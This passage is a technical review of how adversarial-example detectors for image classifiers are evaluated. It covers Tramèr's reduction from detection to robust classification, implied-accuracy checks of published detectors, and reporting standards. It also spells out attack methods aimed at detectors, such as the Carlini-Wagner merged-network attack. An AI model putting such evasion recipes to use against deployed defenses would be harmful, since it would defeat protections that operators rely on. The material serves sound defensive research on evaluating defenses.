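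*Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), a paper on the SFAD detector, makes a weaker version of this argument. It tests SFAD only against attackers who don't know about it. It assumes, without testing it, that an informed attack would be very hard because SFAD combines several tests, and leaves the matter to future work. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge results also count against relying on secrecy, since attackers without the detector's parameters did almost as well as those who had them. A changing collection of detectors could be harder to imitate than a single one, but only a test would show how much harder.

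The usefulness of the uninformed rate depends on who is attacking. If a detector catches 98% of uninformed attacks and no informed ones, it catches

98% × (1 − q)

of all attacks, where q is the informed share. With one informed attack in ten, that is about 88%, which may be well worth having for a service that wants to filter out nuisance attacks. With one in two, it is 49%. The share is also likely to grow after the detector goes into use, because attackers who keep getting caught have a reason to find out why.

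Researchers can use the uninformed rate to rank detectors that all score close to zero against informed attackers, but the ranking only reflects how well the detectors handle ordinary attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues don't claim that their ranking measures security, and it shouldn't be read that way.

### Detectors trained for informed attackers

Detectors may fail because they have never seen an attack aimed at them, and training them on such attacks could fix this. Lapid and colleagues trained the detectors that had scored near zero this way. After this training, the average AUROC against the two informed attacks was 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets. At a false positive rate of 5%, no more than 2% of attacks, on average, both got past the detector and fooled the classifier.

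There are reasons to be cautious about such a complete recovery. Lapid and colleagues ran the tests themselves, using the attack from training and a close relative of it. Attack success also generally rose as the perturbation budget shrank. At the main budget of 16/255, no more than 6% of attacks succeeded on any detector, but at other budgets up to 17% did. The best possible attack would succeed at least as often with a larger budget, since every change allowed under a smaller budget is still allowed. The tests at the larger budget must therefore have missed some adversarial images, and the true success rate there is higher than reported. Tramèr's 2021 argument that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification is another reason for doubt.

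*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) reports much lower numbers for a detector trained with the same general aim. Its method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a copy, called the verifier, to recover the true label of adversarial images. These training images fool the classifier, are hard for the verifier, and produce activations that resemble those of the wrong class. The method is called signature-guided training because the typical activations of each class are its "signature".

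In use, the classifier first picks a class c. If the verifier gives that class the probability p(c), the suspicion score is

A(x) = 1 − p(c),

and the detector rejects the image if the score reaches a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, set so that 5% of clean calibration images assigned to that class would be rejected. On new clean images, the measured false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%, close to the target.

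The tests used three datasets, including STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The results are averages over three training runs. For each run and attack, the tests used 1,000 adversarial images that fooled the classifier into choosing a particular wrong label. All four attacks took the verifier into account. The table gives the detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
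|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, the attack used in training | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| APGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| AutoAttack images refined with PGD | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| CW-style attack, L2 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The verifier misses more than half of the attacks in the first three rows, which all have an L∞ budget of 8/255. These results are poor by the standards of earlier sections, but four simpler detectors, two using the classifier's output and two using its activations, caught at most 2.4% of the L∞ attacks aimed at them. Detecting 39% of attacks could therefore be a better result than detecting 98% if the attacker knows about the detector only in the first case.

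The verifier has a serious weakness against the CW attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones, so at this threshold it did worse than flagging images at random. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.645, because the attacked images scored higher than most clean images but rarely high enough to be flagged.

The better result on STL-10 may be due to image size. The CW attack had an L2 limit of 3.0 on every dataset. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 color image, as in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, that is about 14/255 per value, well above the 8/255 used in training. STL-10 images are normally 96 × 96, which lowers the figure to less than 5/255. If this is the explanation, the result reflects a weaker attack more than an ability to handle L2 attacks. Repeating the experiment with limits scaled to image size would test this explanation.

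Most of the detection performance comes from training on informed attacks. Without it, the AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in the paper's comparison. The signatures did not help detection. A verifier trained without them had a higher average AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.832 compared with 0.791, and let fewer attacks through. The signatures did improve accuracy on clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed both the detector and the attacks, which they built from standard algorithms and ran themselves. They did more than many designers by checking that every adversarial image reached its target class and stayed within its limit, and by reporting the poor L2 results. Their paper on moving detectors between networks, *GraphRectify* (2026), also ends with attacks aimed at the detector, as do their tests of response profiles. But the three L∞ attacks on the verifier are closely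 related, since one is a version of PGD and another finishes with it. Their nearly identical results could mean that the verifier is equally strong against all L∞ attacks, or that all three attacks miss the same weaknesses.

The 39% on CIFAR-10 is therefore best read as an upper limit that may fall when someone else attacks the detector. The code is public, so outsiders can try this without rebuilding the detector. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they attacked.

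## Can a detection claim be checked against results on robust classification?

Readers can check a detection claim against results on robust classification if the paper gives a perturbation budget and enough error rates. Tramèr proved that a detector robust to every perturbation up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and makes no more errors. The classifier would be far too slow to run. But researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so readers have good reason to doubt a detection rate that implies an implausibly good classifier.

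Tramèr compares two hypothetical defenses for CIFAR-10. Defense A is a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defense B can also reject images, and has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted A. B sounds more believable, even though it could be used to build A.

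Halving the distance makes classification much easier. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast training method achieved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack of 42.43% at 8/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 76.14% at 2/255. Comparing a detector with classifiers at half its distance therefore already accounts for detection being the easier task.

### Building the classifier

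Let f be a detector that answers each input with a class label or with ⊥, which means rejection. Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is the probability, for a random image x with true label y, that

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, because ⊥ is not the true label. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk.

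The classifier labels an input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

In a simplified example where each image has one pixel, a clean picture of a cat has the value 100. The detector labels values from 97 to 103 "cat" and values from 110 upward "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust on this picture at ε = 8 because it never labels a value between 92 and 108 "dog". If an attacker changes the pixel to 104, the detector rejects the image, and the classifier searches all values within ε/2 = 4 of it, from 100 to 108, and finds only the label "cat". If the attacker changes the pixel to 106, which is more than ε/2 from the clean value, the search covers 102 to 110 and may return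 "dog".

The proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on an image, the detector fails on it too. Suppose the classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector accepted x̂ and mislabeled it. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector is not robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore mislabels an input within ε of x.
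- The search found nothing. But x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must have rejected the clean image, which also counts as a failure.

The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. Its error on clean images is no higher either, because it copies the detector's label for every clean image that the detector accepts.

The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, the search covers every image within 4/255 of the input. Each of the 3,072 pixel values can take about nine levels, so there are roughly 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient method could look for an accepted image much faster, but it might fail to find one even when one exists.

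Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. It can *correct* only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, such as 111 for 011. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and perturbations to errors. In Tramèr's construction, too, correction works over about half the distance that detection does.

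### The converse, and what it costs

A classifier robust at ε/2 can also be turned into a detector. The detector labels the input, searches everything within ε/2 of it, and rejects the input if anything in that range gets a different label. The detector's robust risk with detection at ε is no higher than the classifier's robust risk at ε/2.

To see why, suppose the detector accepts an image x̂ with a wrong label, where x̂ is within ε of the clean image x. The classifier must then give that same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it also gets the wrong label, which means the classifier wasn't robust on x. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs this halfway point to exist. It exists for the L2 and L∞ norms, but not for an L0 attack that changes a single pixel, because two images can't differ in half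 a pixel.

Unlike the original theorem's construction, the converse's reduces accuracy on clean images. The detector rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports figures for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. That classifier labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under L∞ attacks of 8/255. Taking those figures at face value, a detector built from it would have a robust accuracy with detection of 75.28% at 16/255, but it would reject about 18% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

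Both constructions leave the trained model alone and do their extra work when an input arrives, so they need no more training data. Known limits on robust classifiers that hold however much computing time is available therefore apply to detectors as well. One example is a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By Tramèr's theorem, detectors face the same limit at 2ε. (His paper prints ε/2, which must be a slip, since the theorem halves the distance on the way from detector to classifier.)

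### From published error rates to an implied classifier

Detector papers seldom report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimates it from the rates they do report:

robust risk with detection ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses at the threshold used to measure the FPR. The sum counts an image twice if it fails in two ways, so the true accuracy implied by a paper can be higher than this estimate.

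One of the papers he examines is by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), who tested their detector with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 4, it wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of adversarial ones, and the clean error was 5%. That leaves

100% − 20% − 19% − 5% = 56%.

By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 56% at an L2 distance of 2, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The MNIST result is even harder to believe, because the allowed distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace most digits with digits of another class.

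Tramèr applied the same check to 14 detectors, two of them on two datasets. The 14 include NIC, LID, KD+BU, feature squeezing, the Mahalanobis detector by Lee et al., and detectors by Yin et al., Miller et al., Roth et al., Li et al., Jha et al. and Yu et al.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Baseline classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
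| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
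| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The results for twelve of the 14 detectors imply a classifier better than the baseline, often by a wide margin. None of the twelve papers mentions such a breakthrough. Tramèr chose the detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

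Yu's margin, 7% against 5%, is too small to cast much doubt on the detection claim, and the ImageNet baselines are generally weak because they come from classifiers released in 2019. The gaps for Miller, Li and Raghuram deserve more weight because no plausible baseline would have closed them.

Roth's and Jha's detectors fall below the baseline, but this doesn't show that they work, because the check can only identify suspicious results. The estimate is a lower limit on what their results imply, and a detector can be weak even if its results imply nothing remarkable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already beaten Roth's detector and twelve other defenses in 2020 with better adaptive attacks.

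### The same claims against 2026 baselines

A detection claim that looked impossible in 2021 might look ordinary once classifiers improve, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen slowly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) put the best result at about 67% in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel lists 75.28% as the record in July 2026, but that result also dates from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard.

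RobustBench doesn't cover the exact distances in Tramèr's table. But a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the distance grows, so the highest accuracy on the leaderboard at a smaller distance is an upper limit for every classifier listed there at the larger distance. This limit is enough to settle four cases.

| Detector | Implied accuracy | Baseline in 2021 | Record in 2026, at a smaller distance |
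|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (CIFAR-10) | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Li (CIFAR-10) | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Yin (CIFAR-10) | 90% at L2 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% at L2 0.5 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (ImageNet) | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

All four still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's L∞ models also can't match NIC's 96% on CIFAR-10, because none of them labels more than 95.23% of *clean* images correctly. That comparison is a little unfair, since the models' designers aimed for robustness at 8/255, and a network trained for 2/255 could be more accurate. The leaderboard's distances are too different from the ones needed to check most of the other detectors.

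The check also works on newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues trained detectors on informed attacks and found that, at an FPR of 5% and a main budget of 16/255, no more than 2% of attacks got through on average. This implies a classifier whose robust accuracy at half that budget, 8/255, is 93% minus the clean error. That would be a new record unless their classifiers mislabeled more than 17% of clean CIFAR-10 images. With a clean error of 5%, the implied accuracy would be 88%, close to the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people on attacked images. People fall short of 100% because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Because the implied accuracy is so high, the true success rate of attacks on those detectors is probably well above 2%.

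The detection claim in *Learning to Verify* does not look suspicious when checked against results on robust classification. Its verifier caught about 39% of informed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Subtracting the false positives leaves an implied robust accuracy of roughly a third at 4/255, before subtracting the clean error. Classifiers had already reached 79% at that distance in 2021.

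### Certified defenses

The proof behind a certified defense covers every perturbation within the budget, so a weak attack cannot inflate the defense's results. Certified defenses therefore give a cleaner test of whether detection really gains about a factor of two in distance. Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10.

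| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The results nearly match, and the detector runs fast enough to use. Tramèr takes this as support for his view that, with current techniques, detection works at about twice the distance that robust classification does, and no further. The support is modest because it rests on one pair of defenses at two budgets. The theorem also doesn't require the results to match. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so it would not be surprising for a slow classifier to have a much better certificate.

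### Could a slow classifier really be that good?

The check depends on the assumption that robust classification is hard even with unlimited computing time, which the theorem doesn't prove. A detector with a surprising result implies a surprisingly robust but very slow classifier. If unlimited computing time made robust classification easy, that implication would give no reason to doubt the detection claim.

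Tramèr gives two reasons to doubt that extra computation makes robust classification much easier. First, robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones. Second, the slow classifier uses its extra computation only when labeling an input, which should help less than unlimited training would. Bartoldson and colleagues complicate the first reason. They estimate that even with unlimited data, current methods would need about 10³⁰ training operations to reach human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so training compute is also a limit, though this doesn't affect the second reason.

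More direct evidence comes from defenses that do extra work on each input, such as trying to clean the image before classifying it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of these defenses, which took between 2 and 518 times as long as their underlying classifiers. None improved significantly on the best ordinary robust classifiers, and four made their own underlying classifier worse. One defense's reported accuracy of 79.2% fell to 66.6% in the new test, the same as without the defense. The slowest defense fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

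Extra computing time helped in some cases. A defense that took 176 times as long raised an unprotected classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but that is only about half of what good robust classifiers achieved without the delay. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), certified accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.2% when the system spent eight times as long on each image. But certified accuracy is where extra computing time ought to help, for the reason Tramèr gives.

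Croce and colleagues point out that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that run an optimization on each input, as the classifier in Tramèr's theorem does. A comparison with the leaderboard could therefore miss a slow classifier that is more robust than any listed, though Croce and colleagues found no sign of one in their nine tests.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, have since shown that extra computing time can help a defender in principle. They constructed a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task consists of continuing long, partly encrypted computations, so the result has little bearing on photographs. Gluch and colleagues accept Tramèr's equivalence "if computation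 is disregarded" but note that it doesn't apply to their setting, where attackers may submit any input.

For language models that reason before answering, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that more reasoning can improve robustness. But Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the effect reverses if attackers can see the reasoning steps. In theory, more computation at inference could also make image classifiers much more robust, but nobody has yet used it to do so.

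### Fixed attacks, missing rates and patches

A fairer objection is that a reported detection rate may not be a claim about the worst case. Most of the 14 papers report only detection rates on particular attacks, and Tramèr openly treats those rates as approximations of the worst case. A researcher who wrote "we caught 95% of these images" could reply that this was true and that they had promised nothing about other images.

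Both positions are reasonable, and the check is useful under either. It shows that a detector couldn't achieve its measured rate against the best attack unless its designers have also made a breakthrough in classification, but it rarely shows that the measurement itself is wrong. The objection is weaker for Raghuram's detector, because the test used adaptive attacks to try to find the worst case.

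Many papers can't be checked this way. Some give only an AUROC, which doesn't fix the FPR and FNR at any one threshold. CW and similar attacks have no preset budget, so someone has to decide which ε their results represent.

The theorem does not cover patch attacks, which can change one connected region of the image by any amount. The usual measure of a patch is the number of pixels it covers, which violates the triangle inequality, so the second case of the proof fails. For example, if one small patch in the top left corner turns image A into image B, and another small patch in the bottom right corner turns B into image C, a single patch that turns A into C would have to cover nearly the whole image.

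The factor of two can also disappear when the defender sees the test inputs before choosing a model. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) explains that the converse doesn't carry over directly to that setting, because known results guarantee that the classifier is robust around the input it received, but the argument requires robustness around every input the attacker could have sent. The paper therefore uses a version that searches only a third of the distance.

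### When rejection has a cost

The most substantial reply comes from Chen and colleagues, including Raghuram. They object that robust accuracy with detection penalizes rejecting a clean image but not rejecting a barely changed one. Their example is CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on adversarial images. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT has a respectable robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% and rejects only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of test images, it rejects some perturbation no larger than 0.02. Such rejections matter for systems like self-driving cars, which can't skip an input.

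They propose a stricter measure with a setting α between 0 and 1. Up to a distance of αε, the system must label the image correctly, and beyond that it may reject. With α = 0, this is Tramèr's metric, and with α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. Their main theorem, for problems with two classes, extends the converse to the cases in between. With the best choice of its free parameter, the classifier needs to be robust at

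(1 + α)ε / 2.

For α = 0 this is ε/2, as before. For α = 0.5 it is 0.75ε, so a defender who must not reject small perturbations gains much less from the option to reject.

Chen and colleagues also made a version of the converse's slow detector that is fast enough to run in practice. Their method, CPR, uses a few steps of PGD to look for a nearby image with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, it searches only within about 1.4/255 of the input, while the theorem would require 4/255 for an attack budget of 8/255. They chose the smaller radius to limit the loss of clean accuracy, and at that radius CPR rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

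They ran a set of adaptive attacks against CPR on 1,000 test images. Its best robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255, higher than that of the five rival methods they tested. An ideal detector built from the best classifier of 2021 would have reached 79% at 8/255. Even a strong practical detector was therefore well short of what the theorem allows, while most of the detectors in Tramèr's table appeared to far exceed it.

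## What must a paper report for its detector to be comparable with others?

A detector paper must report the victim classifier, the attacks and their budgets, the false positive rate, and the result of an attack aimed at the detector itself. Researchers have published similar advice since 2017, but recent papers still omit important items, and not always the same ones.

### The published advice

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 test of ten detectors with five recommendations. They expected many of these to seem obvious, yet most of the papers they had tested followed none of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues (2019), gives guidelines for defenses in general. MEAD and a 2021 paper by Tramèr each add another requirement.

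| Advice | Source | Disagreement it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Use strong iterative attacks, not only FGSM or JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | High rates that come from a weak attack |
| Show that an attack aimed at the detector fails | Carlini and Wagner, 2019 guidelines | Informed and uninformed attackers under one label |
| Give detection rate and FPR, at least at 1% FPR | Carlini and Wagner | Different thresholds |
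| Test on more than MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | Results that hold only for simple images |
| Release the code | Carlini and Wagner, 2019 guidelines | Faulty reimplementations |
| State the attacker's knowledge, norm and budget | 2019 guidelines | Attacks of different sizes |
| Take the worst result over several attacks on each image | 2019 guidelines, MEAD | The choice of a single attack |
| Report robust accuracy with detection | Tramèr | Different ideas of what counts as a success |

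Accuracy can't replace the two rates in the third row. An accuracy of 60% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images could mean that the detector catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches every attack but also rejects 80% of clean images.

The advice about MNIST came from testing detectors on CIFAR-10. Those whose designers had tested only on MNIST typically left the classifier inaccurate, missed even FGSM, or were easier to evade than the rest of the ten detectors.

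For the attack on the detector, Carlini and Wagner gave a recipe that works when the detector is a neural network. It merges the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class called "adversarial". Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's raw score for class i, before softmax, and let D(x) be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. The extra class gets the score

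(D(x) + 1) · max over i of Z(x)ᵢ.

Suppose the highest raw score is 10. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 5 and loses to an ordinary class. An attacker can then run the standard CW attack on the merged network, and any image that gets a wrong ordinary label has fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack initially failed against dropout uncertainty because that measure is computed from probabilities instead of raw scores, which kept the attack from finding a workable balance between its goals.

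A detector that misses ordinary attacks needs no further testing. A limited-knowledge test is informative only if the detector catches ordinary attacks but fails against a perfect-knowledge adversary. If a good perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker with less information should fail too.

The 2019 guidelines include simple checks on that condition. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. The tests by Lapid and colleagues fail the second check, because attack success generally rose as the budget shrank.

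### Where the recommendations conflict

Requiring adaptive attacks makes it harder to give all detectors a common test. If every detector needs its own attack, two detection rates reflect different attacks as well as different detectors. Carlini and Wagner's distance measure partly avoids this problem, because distances are on the same scale even if the attacks differ.

Using the strongest known attack also makes results harder to compare over time, because stronger attacks have appeared since 2017. Including older attacks still lets readers compare a new paper's results with earlier ones, as long as the paper also tests newer attacks.

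If a paper reports only the worst case over several attacks, readers can't tell which attack caused it. The same runs also produce the results for each attack, so the paper can report both with almost no extra work.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The detection rate at 1% FPR describes the detector, while robust accuracy with detection describes the whole system. The detection rate doesn't measure how many clean images the classifier mislabels. Not everyone uses 1% either, and 5% has become common. Reporting a full ROC curve would settle the disagreement over which FPR to use.

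### Why a leaderboard for detectors is harder to run

RobustBench made robust classifiers comparable by leaving their designers few choices about how to evaluate them. Its maintainers fix the dataset and the perturbation norm and budget, run AutoAttack on the submitted models, and share the weights of many of them. They can also lower a model's listed accuracy if someone finds a better attack on it.

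This works because the leaderboard includes only models that AutoAttack can test properly. A model must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization on each input. Many detectors would break these rules. Dropout uncertainty is random, and so is the batch of images that LID uses for comparison. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values and KoALA counts activations, and neither operation gives an attacker a useful gradient.

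The threshold is easier to deal with. A leaderboard could require each entry to be a function that returns either a class or a rejection, and rank the entries by robust accuracy with detection. Designers could then choose their own thresholds, because rejecting clean images would lower their score. The leaderboard could include both KoALA, which replaces the classifier's last layer, and detectors that leave the classifier unchanged. However, an entry with a weak detector could rank high because its classifier is strong. A separate ranking with one fixed classifier would isolate the detector's contribution, but it would exclude KoALA. Detectors trained on adversarial examples would probably need their own ranking too.

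The attack is the hardest part to standardize. AutoAttack needs no tuning when it attacks a classifier alone, but an attack on a classifier and a detector together has to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector, and the right balance depends on the detector.

The *detectors review* site by Aldahdooh and colleagues is the closest to a shared benchmark of anything described so far, but it tests detectors only against uninformed attackers and has had little visible influence on recent work. Li and Shoukry cite the review for its classification of defenses but ran feature squeezing and MagNet in their own setup. Neither *GraphRectify* nor *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, both from 2026, reports results from the site or any other detector leaderboard.

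Researchers who study backdoors can compare detectors more easily because they have a shared benchmark, BackdoorBench. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used it to compare their functional attribution method with earlier ones across seven attacks and four datasets. Their method averaged 0.93 on the benchmark's defense effectiveness rating, and the next best averaged 0.83. A shared test may be easier to run for backdoors because an attacker plants them in advance, so every detector can be tested on the same tampered networks, whereas a good adversarial example has to be made for the particular detector.

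### What recent papers report

The table compares four papers from 2025 and 2026.

| | *GraphRectify* | *A Unified Detection Framework* | Li and Shoukry | *Learning to Verify* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, versions of APGD and CW | FGSM, BIM, CW, DeepFool, Diff-PGD | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack | PGD, APGD, AutoAttack with PGD, a version of CW |
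| Budget | L∞ 8/255 | Not stated | L∞ 2/255 and 4/255 | L∞ 8/255, L2 3.0 |
| Attacks used in training | PGD on the classifier | Not stated | None | PGD on classifier and detector |
| Threshold | Fixed at 0.5 | Set by a trained classifier | None, flags disagreement | Set for 5% FPR on clean images |
| Main metrics | AUROC, accuracy | AUROC, recall, specificity, four others | Precision, recall, detection rate | AUROC, detection rate at 5% FPR |
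| Attack on the detector | All four attacks | None reported | Unclear | All four attacks |
| Repeated runs | Three | None reported | None reported | Three |
| Code | No link | Released | Promised | Released |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset that all four papers use, and the classifiers they use with it also differ. GraphRectify protects ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Li and Shoukry use ResNet-18, and the unified framework's attacks mainly target ResNet and DenseNet models.

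The unified framework paper reports recall (the detection rate) and specificity (1 minus the FPR), but not how large the perturbations were. The GraphRectify paper states the perturbation budget but omits the FPR. Readers therefore can't compare the two detectors directly, even on FGSM, which both papers use.

The framework's results also show why the choice of attacks matters. It matched or beat LID and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues in simpler tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the Mahalanobis detector in harder ones, such as CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. Its designers attribute this to unstable covariance estimates when there are many classes and activations. That may be right, but both the dataset and the attack differ between these examples, so we can't tell from them which caused the drop. To their credit, the designers reported the weaker results,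 which they would have missed if they had tested only FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10.

### GraphRectify and its 2,700 results

GraphRectify addresses a problem that comparisons usually ignore. A detector that uses a classifier's activations stops working when an engineer replaces the classifier, because the new network's activations mean something different. The old detector had an average AUROC of 0.299 when applied directly to a new network, well below chance.

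The method turns the activations from four stages of the network into four lists of 128 numbers, called nodes. It links the nodes according to their similarity, and a small neural network judges the resulting graph. When the classifier changes, GraphRectify keeps this small network and trains only the part that produces the nodes. It also corrects each new node v, using the matching node s from the old classifier:

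corrected node = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, s)).

Here R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no number in a node can change by more than 0.1. However, the old classifier has to run alongside the new one on every input.

The experiment covers three datasets, three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data, five versions of the detector, four attacks and three random seeds, which makes

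3 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,700 results.

All versions of the detector were tested on the same images, with the same random starting points for the attacks. GraphRectify's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. But with 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch scored higher, at 0.789 compared with 0.764. It also did better on STL-10 with up to 10% of the data. A smaller experiment could easily have failed to show these exceptions.

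The count of 2,700 slightly overstates the evidence. The old detector's result when used directly doesn't depend on the amount of new training data, so the designers measured it once and copied it into five columns. That leaves 2,268 separate measurements, from only three seeds. The average gain over training from scratch was 0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.011 between seeds. With three values, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.06, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

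Reporting thousands of results also doesn't make up for omitting the false positive rate (FPR). GraphRectify had an accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, its detection rate was 41.6 percentage points above its FPR. The same accuracy could therefore mean that it caught about 47% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, or about 92% at an FPR of 50%.

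More worryingly, the attacks on the detector may have been weak. Each attack tried to increase

classifier's loss − detector's loss,

where the detector's loss is low when it accepts the image as clean. The two terms had equal weight throughout. The APGD-style attack took 100 steps and PGD took 20, yet GraphRectify detected the longer attack *better*, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.874. The same was true of all five versions of the detector. Single-step FGSM was the hardest to detect, at 0.836, although it may also have fooled the classifier less often, and the paper gives the classifier's accuracy under attack only as an average.

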